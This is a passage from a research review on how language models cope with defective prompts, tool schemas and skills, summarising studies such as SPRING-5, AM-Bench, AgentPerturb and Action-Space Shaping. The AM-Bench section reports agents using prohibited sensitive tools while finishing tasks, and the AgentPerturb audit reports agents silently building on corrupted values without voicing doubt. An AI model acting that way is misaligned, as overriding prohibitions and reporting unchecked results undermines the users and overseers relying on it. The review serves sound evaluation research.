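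| DRAFT | Results of its own trial calls | 10.4% | −1.4% to 25.6% |
| Online loop | One transcript per review | 12.9% | −2.8% to 32.6% |
| Single rewrite | All training transcripts at once | 32.9% | 14.4% to 55.0% |
| Repeated rewrites with labels | All transcripts, plus which answers were correct | 58.2% | 35.2% to 79.5% |

EasyTool's result is unsurprising because it reads only the schema and so can't learn a rule that the schema omits. Both EasyTool and DRAFT are Huang's own reimplementations of published methods. The single rewrite's advantage came mostly from having more evidence. With 20 transcripts instead of 172, it removed 14.2% of the excess cost, statistically indistinguishable from the online loop's 10.6% in the same run. The labels in the last row come from the answer key, which a deployed system doesn't have.

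Even the best method without labels removed only a third of the excess cost. Repair may be harder still with transcripts from a strong model, because a model that compensates for the defects produces fewer failures to learn from.

A repair can also create a new defect. One rewritten description correctly explained that a search tool rejects unauthorised requests. When Luna also had a similar tool for checking permissions, the new wording led it to send some search calls to that tool instead, up to 11 of 388 in one run. Neither the flawed descriptions nor Huang's handwritten ones caused any misdirected calls in 2,064 sessions with several tools.

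Huang also ran both models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark with third-party tool descriptions that nobody had deliberately damaged. In the main comparison, Sol answered 200 of 298 queries correctly. Luna correctly answered 94.5% of those 200 and 2% of the 98 that Sol missed. The models therefore succeeded or failed together on most queries, and only about 11 fit the masking pattern, in which the strong model succeeds and the weak one fails. BFCL scores a single call without executing it, so neither model could learn from an error message or try again.

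### Requirements that a prompt leaves out

A tool's hidden rule usually has one correct form, so a model that doesn't know the rule gets the answer wrong. Prompts for writing or advice more often omit preferences, which a model may satisfy by default. In their work on underspecified prompts, Yang and colleagues measured how often models do this.

The researchers took their 60 requirements from three sources: existing prompts, a brainstorm by GPT-4o, and GPT-4o's analysis of mistakes by smaller models. Three people then marked the requirements they considered important for each task, and the researchers kept those that at least one person had marked. They varied which requirements each prompt included, so that each one was present and absent equally often.

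A Python script or a language model judged whether each output met each requirement. A person reviewed 1,095 of these decisions and agreed with 95.6%. That is good agreement, but the researchers counted a requirement as guessed only if the outputs met it at least 98% of the time. A judge that errs in about one case in 23 could make a requirement that the model always meets appear to miss that threshold. The headline result, that models met an unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases, could therefore be an underestimate.

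Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. Accuracy also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt on unstated requirements as on stated ones. A model that meets an unstated requirement under one wording may therefore fail it after an unrelated edit to the prompt.

The study doesn't establish that the stronger models tolerated omissions better, although o3-mini's advantage over the smaller Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in guessing requirements resembles masking. In an analysis of variance, which tests how much of the variation each factor explains, stating the requirement had by far the largest effect on accuracy. The choice of model had no significant effect on accuracy or on how much accuracy fell when the requirement was omitted. The study could easily have missed a real difference, because it tested only three models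 of broadly similar age.

The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. In a 2026 revision, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning. Models met stated requirements 83.6% of the time and unstated ones 59.5%, and they guessed only 25.1% of the unstated requirements. The general pattern also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer reasoning model. The repeat is a useful check, but it comes from the same team with the same method. The share of unstated requirements that models guessed fell from 41.1% to 25.1%, which shows how much it depends on the tasks.

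The finding that model updates harm unstated requirements more often than stated ones held up better. In the two new tasks, the regression rates were 4.3% for unstated requirements and 2.3% for stated ones.

Those updates all went from an older model to a newer one. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports switches in both directions, using prompts that ask a model to judge search results. With one such prompt, Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right, while Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 had got right. The study did not remove anything from the prompt, so Llama 3's lower ability could explain the larger figure even if the prompt had no defect.

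Yang and colleagues also calculate how many outputs a developer must read to have a 95% chance of discovering an unstated requirement:

N = log(1 − 0.95) / log(1 − p)

The chance that a given output reveals the problem, p, is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies to the input, that the model then violates it, and that the developer notices. If the requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model violates it on half of those, and the developer always notices, then p is 0.1 and the developer needs to read 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. If a stronger model violates the requirement on only 5% of those inputs, p falls to 0.01 and the developer needs to read 299 outputs, which is more than most people will read after each edit.

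### Why stating everything is no cure

Stating every requirement in the prompt avoids omissions, but models in tests by Yang and colleagues followed requirements less reliably when given many at once. The tests put up to 19 requirements in one prompt. With a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19, average accuracy was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

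These averages understate the problem for an application in which each output must meet every requirement. If the failures were independent, GPT-4o would satisfy all 19 requirements in about 5% of its outputs and Llama in about 1%.

Some requirements conflict. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners can follow made the models less likely to describe error handling. In 11.4% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered accuracy on the other by more than 5%. Conflicts do not explain other losses. With 19 requirements in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%, and Llama's accuracy on mentioning whether transport was available fell by 63.9%.

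Newer models have the same difficulty at a higher level. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints and checked the results with programs. The strongest model, GPT-5.5, satisfied all the constraints in more than half its answers until there were seven. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below half at six constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. Planning the answer first did not help, and letting the model correct itself or try five times raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

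Vasileva's constraints are artificial ones, such as avoiding a particular letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The models succeeded only about 71% of the time with a single constraint, so the results don't mean that GPT-5.5 can follow at most six ordinary instructions.

Other studies find the same decline with easier instructions and much longer lists. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which 20 models had to include given words in a business report. When the list had 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the decline with the number of instructions has been replicated repeatedly.

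Excess length can therefore also be a latent defect. A prompt with five demanding constraints may work on the strongest model in Vasileva's test and fail on most of the others, even though every statement in it is true and clear. A developer who responds to a weak model's failures by adding explanation may make this defect worse.

### Do better models lose less?

SPRING-5 includes only two models, and Yang and colleagues compared three. *AM-Bench*, a larger experiment by a separate team (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), includes five models, among them Luna and Sol. It uses seven versions of each of 48 agent tasks. One version contains all the necessary information, and the other six make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Each model ran every version in four harnesses (a harness is the software that assembles a model's context and manages its tool calls),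 for a total of 20,160 runs.

The table gives each model's success rate, averaged over the four harnesses. The last column gives the difference in log-odds, which helps distinguish a ceiling effect from compensation.

| Model | All information | Average of six incomplete versions | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.8% | 17.0% | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.0% | 24.8% | 2.6 |
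| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 2.1 |

The two models that performed best with all the information performed worst when information was removed. Sol's performance fell slightly less than Luna's, but Sol still had much more trouble here than on the four SPRING-5 tools that it handled with almost no difficulty.

These results do not prove that capability reduces tolerance. A run that stopped to ask a sensible question counted as a failure, because nobody answered. Each run also had a 300-second limit, and DeepSeek V4 Pro often timed out. Switching the harness from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average on the incomplete versions by 8.6 points and lowered Sol's by 8.1. Still, a developer could not have predicted the second column from the first.

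The results were most extreme for missing constraints, where every model's success rate was zero. In these versions, the request no longer prohibits certain sensitive tools, and the tools' descriptions no longer warn against using them, but the graders still enforce the prohibition. Zero is the expected result, because no text available to the models contains the rule. In one example, the request even invites the agent to use any validation material that seems useful.

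Yet the agents finished the work in 77.5% of these runs, compared with 77.0% when they had all the information. A test that checked only for finished work would have shown a slight improvement, although every finished run with missing information broke a rule. A downgrade test with the same grader would not have found the defect, because that grader misses it on weak and strong models alike.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) hints that the stronger model's advantage shrinks as more information is removed. The researchers deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and gave each model three attempts. With one piece missing, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 23 of 38 tasks at least once and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 17. With two pieces missing, Opus solved 24 of 62 and Sonnet solved 22. The samples are small, and the researchers had kept only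 tasks that Opus could solve with full information, which favours Opus. But the pattern makes sense, because a model can't infer a missing fact from another fact that is also missing.

### The choice of what to remove

The share of omissions that models can make up for differs widely between these studies, largely because the researchers chose what to delete in different ways. Pu and colleagues had a language model score each piece of information for how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it, then gave priority to deleting critical pieces that were hard to guess. They made 215 usable variants of 13 office tasks, and agents reliably inferred the missing information in only 15 (7%). Huang also looked for rules that are hard to guess, and Sol solved the tasks for four of 20 tools. Yang and colleagues did not filter out requirements that were easy to guess, and their models met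 41.1% of the omitted requirements unprompted.

These percentages don't measure how often a strong model masks defects in ordinary artefacts. Researchers would need a sample of omissions made by real authors to estimate that. Such omissions are probably easier to guess than Huang's, since authors tend to leave out what seems obvious to them.

The effect also depends on which information is removed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed details from questions to research agents, which search for sources and write reports. Removing limits on a question's scope or obscuring its technical terms substantially lowered the quality of the answers. Removing the user's preferences had a smaller effect that was often not statistically significant.

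Removing information also doesn't always create a defect. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identified 47 programming problems on which at least two models failed with the original description but succeeded with a vaguer or shorter one, and no model went from success to failure. The original descriptions apparently contained something misleading. An experimenter therefore has to run both versions before calling the shorter one defective.

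In a removal experiment, the two versions differ in a known way, so with enough runs the experimenter can attribute the difference in results to the missing information. The method is less useful to a developer, who doesn't know which fact is missing and has no complete version to compare. Repeated runs on one model are a poor substitute. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), models wrote ten programs for each programming task from an incomplete description. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and the test set, all ten programs behaved identically, so comparing them would not have shown that the description allowed other interpretations.

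A second model can also make the same mistake as the first. Across all the BFCL tools, Luna and Sol both failed on 121 queries, and on 78 of those they made exactly the same wrong call. In 50 of the 121, the description recommended a placeholder such as "dontcare" for a parameter whose declared type doesn't allow it. Leaving the parameter out would have worked, but the description didn't mention that option.

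## Experiments that corrupt or reshape the artefact: does tolerance rise with capability?

Besides omissions, artefacts can contain false statements, leftover instructions and awkward structure. Experiments that plant such faults also check an assumption behind the downgrade test, that stronger models tolerate flawed input better than weaker ones. If that is false for some kind of defect, a weaker model may pass a test that the stronger one fails.

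Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest experiment of this type in *AgentPerturb*. They changed one of four things an agent reads: the user's request, the written procedure for the task (including any skill files), the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool contract (tool names, argument schemas and the fields tools return). Each change removed needed information, added irrelevant information or made something incorrect, giving 12 combinations.

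Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark covering investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long workflows across many software applications. Each model attempted every task once unaltered and once with each of the 12 changes, always in the same harness.

A language model wrote the changes, and another checked that the goal was unchanged and that the task could still be completed. When a change removed something essential, a simulated user would supply it if the agent asked, whereas in AM-Bench asking a sensible question counted as a failure. The incorrect versions also had to be recoverable, and many contain slips such as a misspelt path, a tool name in the wrong case or the wrong rule for numbering items in a list. The results therefore concern defects that a careful reader could work around, which are the ones a strong model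 might mask.

| Model | Capability index | APEX-Agents, unaltered | Relative loss | Toolathlon, unaltered | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 81.0 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 85.5 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 12.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 40.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58 | 64.0 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 40.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53 | 84.0 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.7% |
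| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 72.0 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52 | 88.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 23.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 45 | 68.0 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 42 | 64.0 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 48.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 41 | 56.0 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 22.1% |

APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so its figures are average scores out of 100, while Toolathlon's are success rates. Every model's results fell on both benchmarks. The average dropped from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative loss of 26.4%.

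### A weak link with general capability

The capability index in the table is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several benchmarks. Among these ten models, tolerance rises only loosely with the index. The top three models lost less than half as much, on average, as the other seven, but the rank correlation between the index and tolerance, calculated from the table, is only about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon. With ten models, a correlation needs to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, and Xu and colleagues' tests found no significant link on either benchmark. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

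The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on the index, but V4 Pro lost 4.4% on APEX-Agents and V4 Flash lost 46.6%. Flash had the highest score of all ten models on that benchmark when the artefacts were unaltered, and it was also the least tolerant of alterations.

Flash is not fragile in general. On Toolathlon, it lost slightly less than Pro, and Xu and colleagues found that the ten models' tolerance rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated. In AM-Bench, V4 Flash had the highest success rate of five models when information was removed.

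Some of this disorder is noise, especially on Toolathlon, where each task counts for four percentage points and each model attempted the unaltered version once. V4 Pro solved eight of the 25 unaltered tasks. If it had solved seven, its relative loss would have been 14% instead of 25%. The gap between the DeepSeek models on APEX-Agents is much too large to be noise.

Among the five models with detailed results on both benchmarks, the most damaging change also differed by benchmark. On APEX-Agents, changes to the procedure did the most harm, and irrelevant information hurt more than missing or incorrect information. The instructions for writing redundant procedures called for at least 300 words of unrelated tutorials and tool lists, or for correct steps buried in digressions. The result is further evidence that excess length can be a defect. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's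 request did far more damage than any other change.

### False descriptions that cause no error

Xu and colleagues looked more closely at 67 changes to tools, using only Hunyuan-3-High, a Tencent model. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points. One rewritten description contained the claim that a file-reading tool could open only certain file types. Removing a tool lowered the success rate by 5.3 points, and adding a tool that doesn't exist lowered it by 4.3.

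Their explanation is that an agent can still call a falsely described tool without getting an error, so it has no sign that its understanding is wrong, whereas it notices a missing tool and looks for another way. The evidence for this is thin. There were only 19 cases each of rewritten descriptions and removed tools, and the difference, a net loss of four tasks against one, could easily be chance.

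Other evidence makes the explanation plausible. In SPRING-5, a helpful error message halved the harm from an undocumented rule. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), which introduced Toolathlon, reports no significant correlation between a model's success rate and how often its tool calls raise errors, and suggests that error messages may help models work out how a tool behaves. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) similarly divides faults in tool output into explicit errors and well-formed but wrong values.

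However, false descriptions don't always do much harm. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) swapped the descriptions of two parameters in a tool's documentation, so that `check_in`, for example, would have the text for `check_out` and vice versa. Starting from 600 correct runs for each of four models, they counted how often the swap led to parameter values that departed from the task.

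| Model | Descriptions swapped | Order of descriptions changed | Wrong data types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 21.5% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0% | 19.0% | 49.0% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 6.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 8.2% | 9.8% | 14.2% |

Swapping the descriptions was no worse than listing them in a different order, although only the swap makes the documentation false. The models probably relied on the parameters' names, which still indicated the right meaning. It is much harder to tell from a name such as `check_in` whether the value should be a string or a number, and declaring the wrong type did far more damage. GPT-4o mini, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, was no more tolerant of wrong types than GPT-3.5 Turbo. All four models are old. The published table also includes no rerun with unaltered documentation, so some of the deviations in the first two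 columns may be ordinary variation between runs.

#### What compensation costs

Success rates understate the effect of these defects. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average when it succeeded on an altered task than when it succeeded on an unaltered one. Successes per million tokens fell by 44%. Successful runs used the most tokens when tool contracts were incorrect, because the agent tried one format after another.

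Most successful runs cost about as much as before, so the median hardly changed. A few very long ones account for the increase. A developer who reads two or three typical transcripts would probably find nothing unusual, but checking the average cost or the longest runs could reveal the defect even while the success rate stays high.

#### Failures without a word of doubt

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed an altered task after succeeding on the original. In 27, the agent never flagged a value, conclusion or answer as possibly wrong. In two, it expressed doubt only in passing. In the last, it identified a problem but gave up without asking the user or checking the source. The most common first mistake, made in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later work.

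In one traced failure from APEX-Agents, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition adds for the buyer. The answer depends on two multiples, which express a company's value relative to its earnings:

value added = (buyer's multiple − purchase multiple) × target's earnings = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

The researchers had deleted the buyer's multiple from the notes of an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. Like the date of 27/02/2026 in the repair firm's booking list, the missing fact was available. But the agent searched the deck only for the earnings figure, multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported 2,097.

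The audit cannot establish how often agents notice a defect, because it examined only failures and so left out any run in which the agent noticed the defect and recovered. It also covers little of the damage, since only ten of the 30 failures came from APEX-Agents, where the model's average score fell by 41 points across about 300 altered runs. The audit does show that a defect can make a model fail without leaving any sign in what the model writes.

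### Sound schemas that some models cannot use

A downgrade test rests on the idea that a failure on the weaker model points to a defect. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, showed that a model can also fail because a perfectly correct schema has the wrong shape for it. They wrote software that rewrites a schema without changing what an agent can do with it, and translates every call back into the original action. It uses nine operators, shown here with a tool that sets a thermostat:

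- Two change the boundaries between tools. *Merging* combines the thermostat tool with others into a single tool, and the model names the operation it wants in an argument. *Splitting* creates separate tools for heating, cooling and so on.
- Four change the appearance of a single tool, by nesting its arguments inside an object, renaming it, deleting its descriptions or reordering its arguments.
- Three spread one action over several calls. In a *transaction*, the model opens a session, writes each argument separately and commits. With *reference resolution*, it first exchanges a value such as "upstairs" for a code. With *schema discovery*, it has to request a list of available methods and their arguments before calling one.

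Different settings of these operators produced 31 variants of the original schema. Liu and colleagues ran nine open-weight models on all of them and two closed models on a smaller selection, using the same 2,748 requests each time. A run succeeded only if the actions carried out exactly matched the correct ones. If a call violated the schema, the model received an error and could try again.

Success ranged from zero to 97%. The table gives results for five of the models when each domain's tools are merged into one. The three merged versions differ only in where the arguments go. The flat version has a separate optional field for every argument of every operation. The nested version puts the arguments in one shared object, and the union version has a separate object for each operation.

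| Model | Original schema | Merged, flat | Merged, nested | Merged, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | 83% | 20% | 82% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | 75% | 43% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 69% | 46% | 50% |

The flat version does not hurt Qwen3.5-27B but severely degrades Gemma-4-12B's results, and the union version hurts neither. On the nested version, Qwen3.5-27B falls from the best result in the table to 20%, well below the older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B. A ceiling effect cannot produce this reversal. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, uses the same nested structure, so the structure is not unusual.

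Switching between equivalent schemas also changed the scores of the two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, by 32 points each. They were weak on variants that present a large catalogue of tools at once, while most of the open models had more difficulty with multi-call procedures.

#### Equivalent is not defective

These merged schemas contain no false statements and omit nothing the model needs, so they are not defective in the way that a missing date format is a defect. If Gemma-4-12B scores zero on a flat merge, the cause is a mismatch between the schema and the model.

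The result still matters when an artefact moves to a different model, because a good score on the source model doesn't guarantee a good score on the target, even if a reviewer has checked every sentence. A bad score on the target may come from a poor fit between the artefact and the model, rather than from a defect in the artefact or a model below the capability floor. An evaluator can test for poor fit by keeping the artefact's information the same and changing its shape, for example by splitting one merged tool into several.

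Liu and colleagues found evidence that such failures often have little to do with understanding the task. They reran the test and executed malformed calls as the action the model evidently intended. On the flat merge, this raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate by 69 points. The model had usually picked the right action but called it by its original name, which the merged schema no longer offered as a tool. Forcing the first call to follow the schema raised the model's success rate from 7% to 74%.

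Merging tools was again among the most damaging changes on four public benchmarks. It cut Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on BFCL from 73% to about 6%, although the flat merge in the main experiment had lowered the same model's score by only one point. The tasks differed, but the software for the public benchmarks also dropped invalid calls without an error message or a second attempt, so part of the tolerance in the main experiment may have come from being able to recover from invalid calls.

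#### Where newer and larger models do better

Some variants fit the premise well. Qwen3-4B succeeded on 77% of requests with the original schema, 28% with transactions and 7% with schema discovery. Most of the other older models also did badly on these two variants, while the newer Qwen3.5 models stayed at 75% or above.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were better at tolerating the loss of meaningful tool names. Replacing the names with meaningless codes such as `fn_1748c5`, while keeping the descriptions intact, cut the 7B model's success rate from 54% to 27%. The 14B model lost three points and the 32B model lost nothing. A tool's name and description usually carry the same information, and the larger models could manage with either. A developer who tested the coded names only on the 32B model would not have found out that the 7B model depends on meaningful ones.

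The effect varies across models and tests. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, meaningless names changed Llama-3.1-8B's success rate by no more than three points. But *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that slight noise in tool names reduced the same model's accuracy in choosing a tool from 58.1% to 37.1%, again with the descriptions intact. The tasks were different, and a slightly wrong name may mislead a model more than a meaningless one. Changing a tool's description can also disrupt a small model. In a case from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters made a call correctly with the original description but abandoned it when the description was paraphrased.

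### Wording, typos and format

Many more experiments have varied the wording or layout of ordinary prompts. Most of these changes, like Liu's, keep the meaning intact, so the experiments measure sensitivity to form. This matters for masking because a model that reacts to an irrelevant comma may also react unpredictably to a real flaw.

The clearest evidence that scale helps comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed in details such as letter case and separators. Instead of counting changed answers, they measured how much each combination of words contributed to the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer. For a pair of words such as "green hand", an idiom for a beginner, the contribution of the combination is:

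score with both words − score with only "green" − score with only "hand" + score with neither

They then compared these contributions between templates. Their index is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if every important contribution disappears or reverses. Larger models in the same series had lower scores. Instruction-tuned models were more stable than base models, and including one worked example in the prompt also improved stability. The pattern held when they paraphrased prompts or reordered instructions on open-ended tasks.

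Larger models are steadier internally, but even the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had an index of 1.27. In the researchers' illustrations, 60–80% of the important contributions changed substantially although the model's answer stayed the same. The index correlates with how consistently a model answers, but it doesn't directly measure accuracy.

Two other studies measured accuracy and reached less reassuring conclusions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, spaces, stray quotation marks and other noise to six multiple-choice benchmarks. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested questions about images in 48 formats, which combined four sets of option labels, four ways of punctuating a label and three ways of separating the options. The next table compares smaller and larger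 models from the same family. It gives the average loss under the worst change of each type for the first study and the gap between the best and the worst format for the second.

| Study | What varied | Models, small to large | Loss or gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Typos and other changes to words | Qwen3 4B, 8B, 32B | 9.3, 8.5, 7.5 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Padding before and after the prompt | Qwen3 4B, 8B, 32B | 7.2, 16.5, 5.4 |
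| Romanou and colleagues | Typos and other changes to words | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 9.4, 7.1 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Padding before and after the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 21.6, 10.5 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 48 answer formats | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 32B | 9.1, 2.7 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 48 answer formats | Gemma 3 4B, 27B | 3.9, 5.9 |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 48 answer formats | GPT-5.2 nano, mini | 4.2, 4.2 |

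Romanou and colleagues say their results challenge the idea that scale removes sensitivity, and their figures support a limited version of that claim. The largest open model in each family lost less than the smallest, but the middle Qwen model was by far the most sensitive to padding, and even the largest models lost about seven points to noisy words. Sensitivity is harder to predict from size across families. Averaged over all types of change, GPT-5 lost 5.1 points and the much smaller Qwen3-32B lost 3.6, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least, at 2.6 points, and letting it reason step by step made little difference to its sensitivity to the most damaging word-level changes.

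A single change to the prompts changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. When a developer picks a "stronger" model by a narrow margin on one benchmark, that margin may therefore depend on how the benchmark's prompts are punctuated.

Rosenthal and colleagues found an exception in Gemma 3, where the larger model was more sensitive to format. The 4B model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so a bad format may have had less room to lower its score. In the Qwen family, where size did help, the 7B model still beat the 32B model in seven of the 48 formats.

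Part of the cause is how a model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which doesn't depend on the model's reasoning ability. Some tokenizers combine the opening bracket and the letter in "(A)" into one token, so the model never receives "A" by itself, even though it has to answer "A". Gemma 3's tokenizer always keeps the letter separate, and Gemma 3 had the smallest variation in the main comparison of seven models.

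### The benefit of scale depends on the error

The experiments so far change what a model reads before it starts work. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, instead corrupted a half-finished solution. They gave 13 models school mathematics problems with the first few steps already worked out, and compared how the models performed when those steps were correct and when they were corrupted. An agent faces a similar situation when it receives intermediate results from another program, or reads a skill file whose worked example contains a mistake.

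They tested five kinds of corruption on 100 problems each. The last column below gives the estimated additional share of its original accuracy that a model keeps when it is ten times larger.

| Corruption | Average loss in points | Benefit of tenfold size |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic, such as 42 + 14 = 54 | 18.0 | 19.4% |
| Units changed midway, such as minutes to seconds | 8.6 | 6.5% |
| A claim that the problem's author believes a wrong result | 2.8 | 2.6% |
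| Skipped steps | 2.2 | 3.1% |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | 0.4 | 0.6% |

Scale helped most with wrong arithmetic. Gemma 3 4B fell from 95% to 39% and Ministral 3B from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did not drop. In one example, Gemini called the wrong figure a typo, recalculated it and got the right answer. On a different problem with a similar mistake, GPT-4o mini used the wrong figure in the next step without comment.

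Even here, percentages exaggerate the advantage of some strong models. GPT-5.2 lost only 7 points (from 99% to 92%) while Ministral 3B lost 58, but their log-odds fell by similar amounts, about 2.2 and 2.7. Much of the difference between these two models is therefore a ceiling effect, although the estimate for GPT-5.2 depends on a single failure with the correct steps. Sonnet and Gemini are better evidence of true compensation because their accuracy didn't fall.

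Changed units hurt the larger models more than wrong arithmetic did, with GPT-5.2 losing eight points and Qwen3-235B losing seven. In these cases the arithmetic is right and only the unit is unexpected, so recalculating the step doesn't reveal a contradiction. Some of the losses are debatable because many of the problems don't specify a unit for the answer, so a correct time in seconds could be marked wrong.

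Skipped steps and extra remarks had little effect on most models of any size, so larger models had little room to do better. The finding about extra remarks doesn't carry over to long agent tasks, because irrelevant information did a lot of harm on APEX-Agents. The estimates of how much scale helps are rough, because the researchers had to guess the sizes of several of the largest models, which the developers don't publish.

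### Which defects strong models tolerate

Strong models handle a defect most reliably when the correct information is still available and visibly conflicts with the mistake. They can redo a wrong sum, or rely on a tool's description when its name is meaningless. The newest models also follow complicated calling procedures that older ones fail to follow. A developer who tests only on a strong model should expect it to mask defects like these.

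Capability protects much less when nothing in the text or the tool's response contradicts the error. A model that relies on a false description of a file reader may never try to open the file, so it never receives an error message that could correct it. The zero success rate with deleted prohibitions in AM-Bench is an extreme case. Long, irrelevant procedures and changed units are intermediate cases, where the models had what they needed but often used it badly. A defect in this second group may be equally visible on strong and weak models, or invisible on both, and either way a downgrade test adds little.

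A general ranking cannot separate these cases, because it averages results over many tasks whose instructions are mostly sound. It also doesn't show which tool formats a model was trained on, and these may differ between two models with the same overall score. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on the original schema alone, its success rate with schema discovery rose by only six points. Training on seven schema variants, including schema discovery, raised that rate by 68 points. The improvement extended to new combinations of the trained changes but not to new kinds of change.

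A small trial on the intended model is more informative. Liu and colleagues checked how well small tests predicted how the schema variants would rank in difficulty for a model. Results from 36 simple instructions written from the schema had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the full results. The correlation rose to 0.72 with 36 real requests and 0.81 with 100. The simple instructions were misleading because a model can follow a format in isolation but fail to follow it during a longer task. Six of the seven older models followed the schema-discovery procedure on at least 67% of isolated calls, but none of those six succeeded on more than 29% of the real requests.

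## Experiments that move the same artefact from one model to another

In the experiments described so far, the researchers altered the artefacts themselves. Other researchers have taken an artefact that already works on one model and run the same text on others, as a developer does when moving a skill to a cheaper model. These artefacts are closer to those in real use, but a poor result is harder to interpret because it may come from a hidden defect, a poor fit or the capability floor.

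### Steps that a skill leaves implicit

*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a strong model masks gaps in a skill by carrying out steps the skill doesn't mention, such as inspecting a file before editing it. A weaker model leaves those steps out and fails.

To look for such steps, they run a strong and a weak model on the same tasks with the same skill and compare what the models do. Raw transcripts are hard to compare because models use different commands and styles, so another language model first turns each pair of transcripts into two lists of steps. Each step gets one of six fixed roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short, specific name, such as `formula_write_or_repair`.

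An edit distance then measures how far apart the lists are, as the lowest total penalty for pairing their steps in order. A pair adds 0 if both labels match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the name matches, and 1 if neither does. Each unpaired step adds 1.

Suppose the repair firm has a skill for booking visits. The strong model works out the date format before it books, but the weak model guesses it, gets an error and tries again.

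| Strong model | Weak model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setup: list earlier bookings | Setup: read the request | 0.5 |
| Setup: work out the date format | (none) | 1 |
| Execute: book the visit | Execute: book the visit | 0 |
| Validate: read the booking back | Recover: swap day and month | 1 |
| (none) | Execute: book the visit | 1 |
| Output: tell the customer the date | Output: report that the task is done | 0.5 |

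The costs add up to 4.0. Dividing by the total number of steps makes long and short runs comparable:

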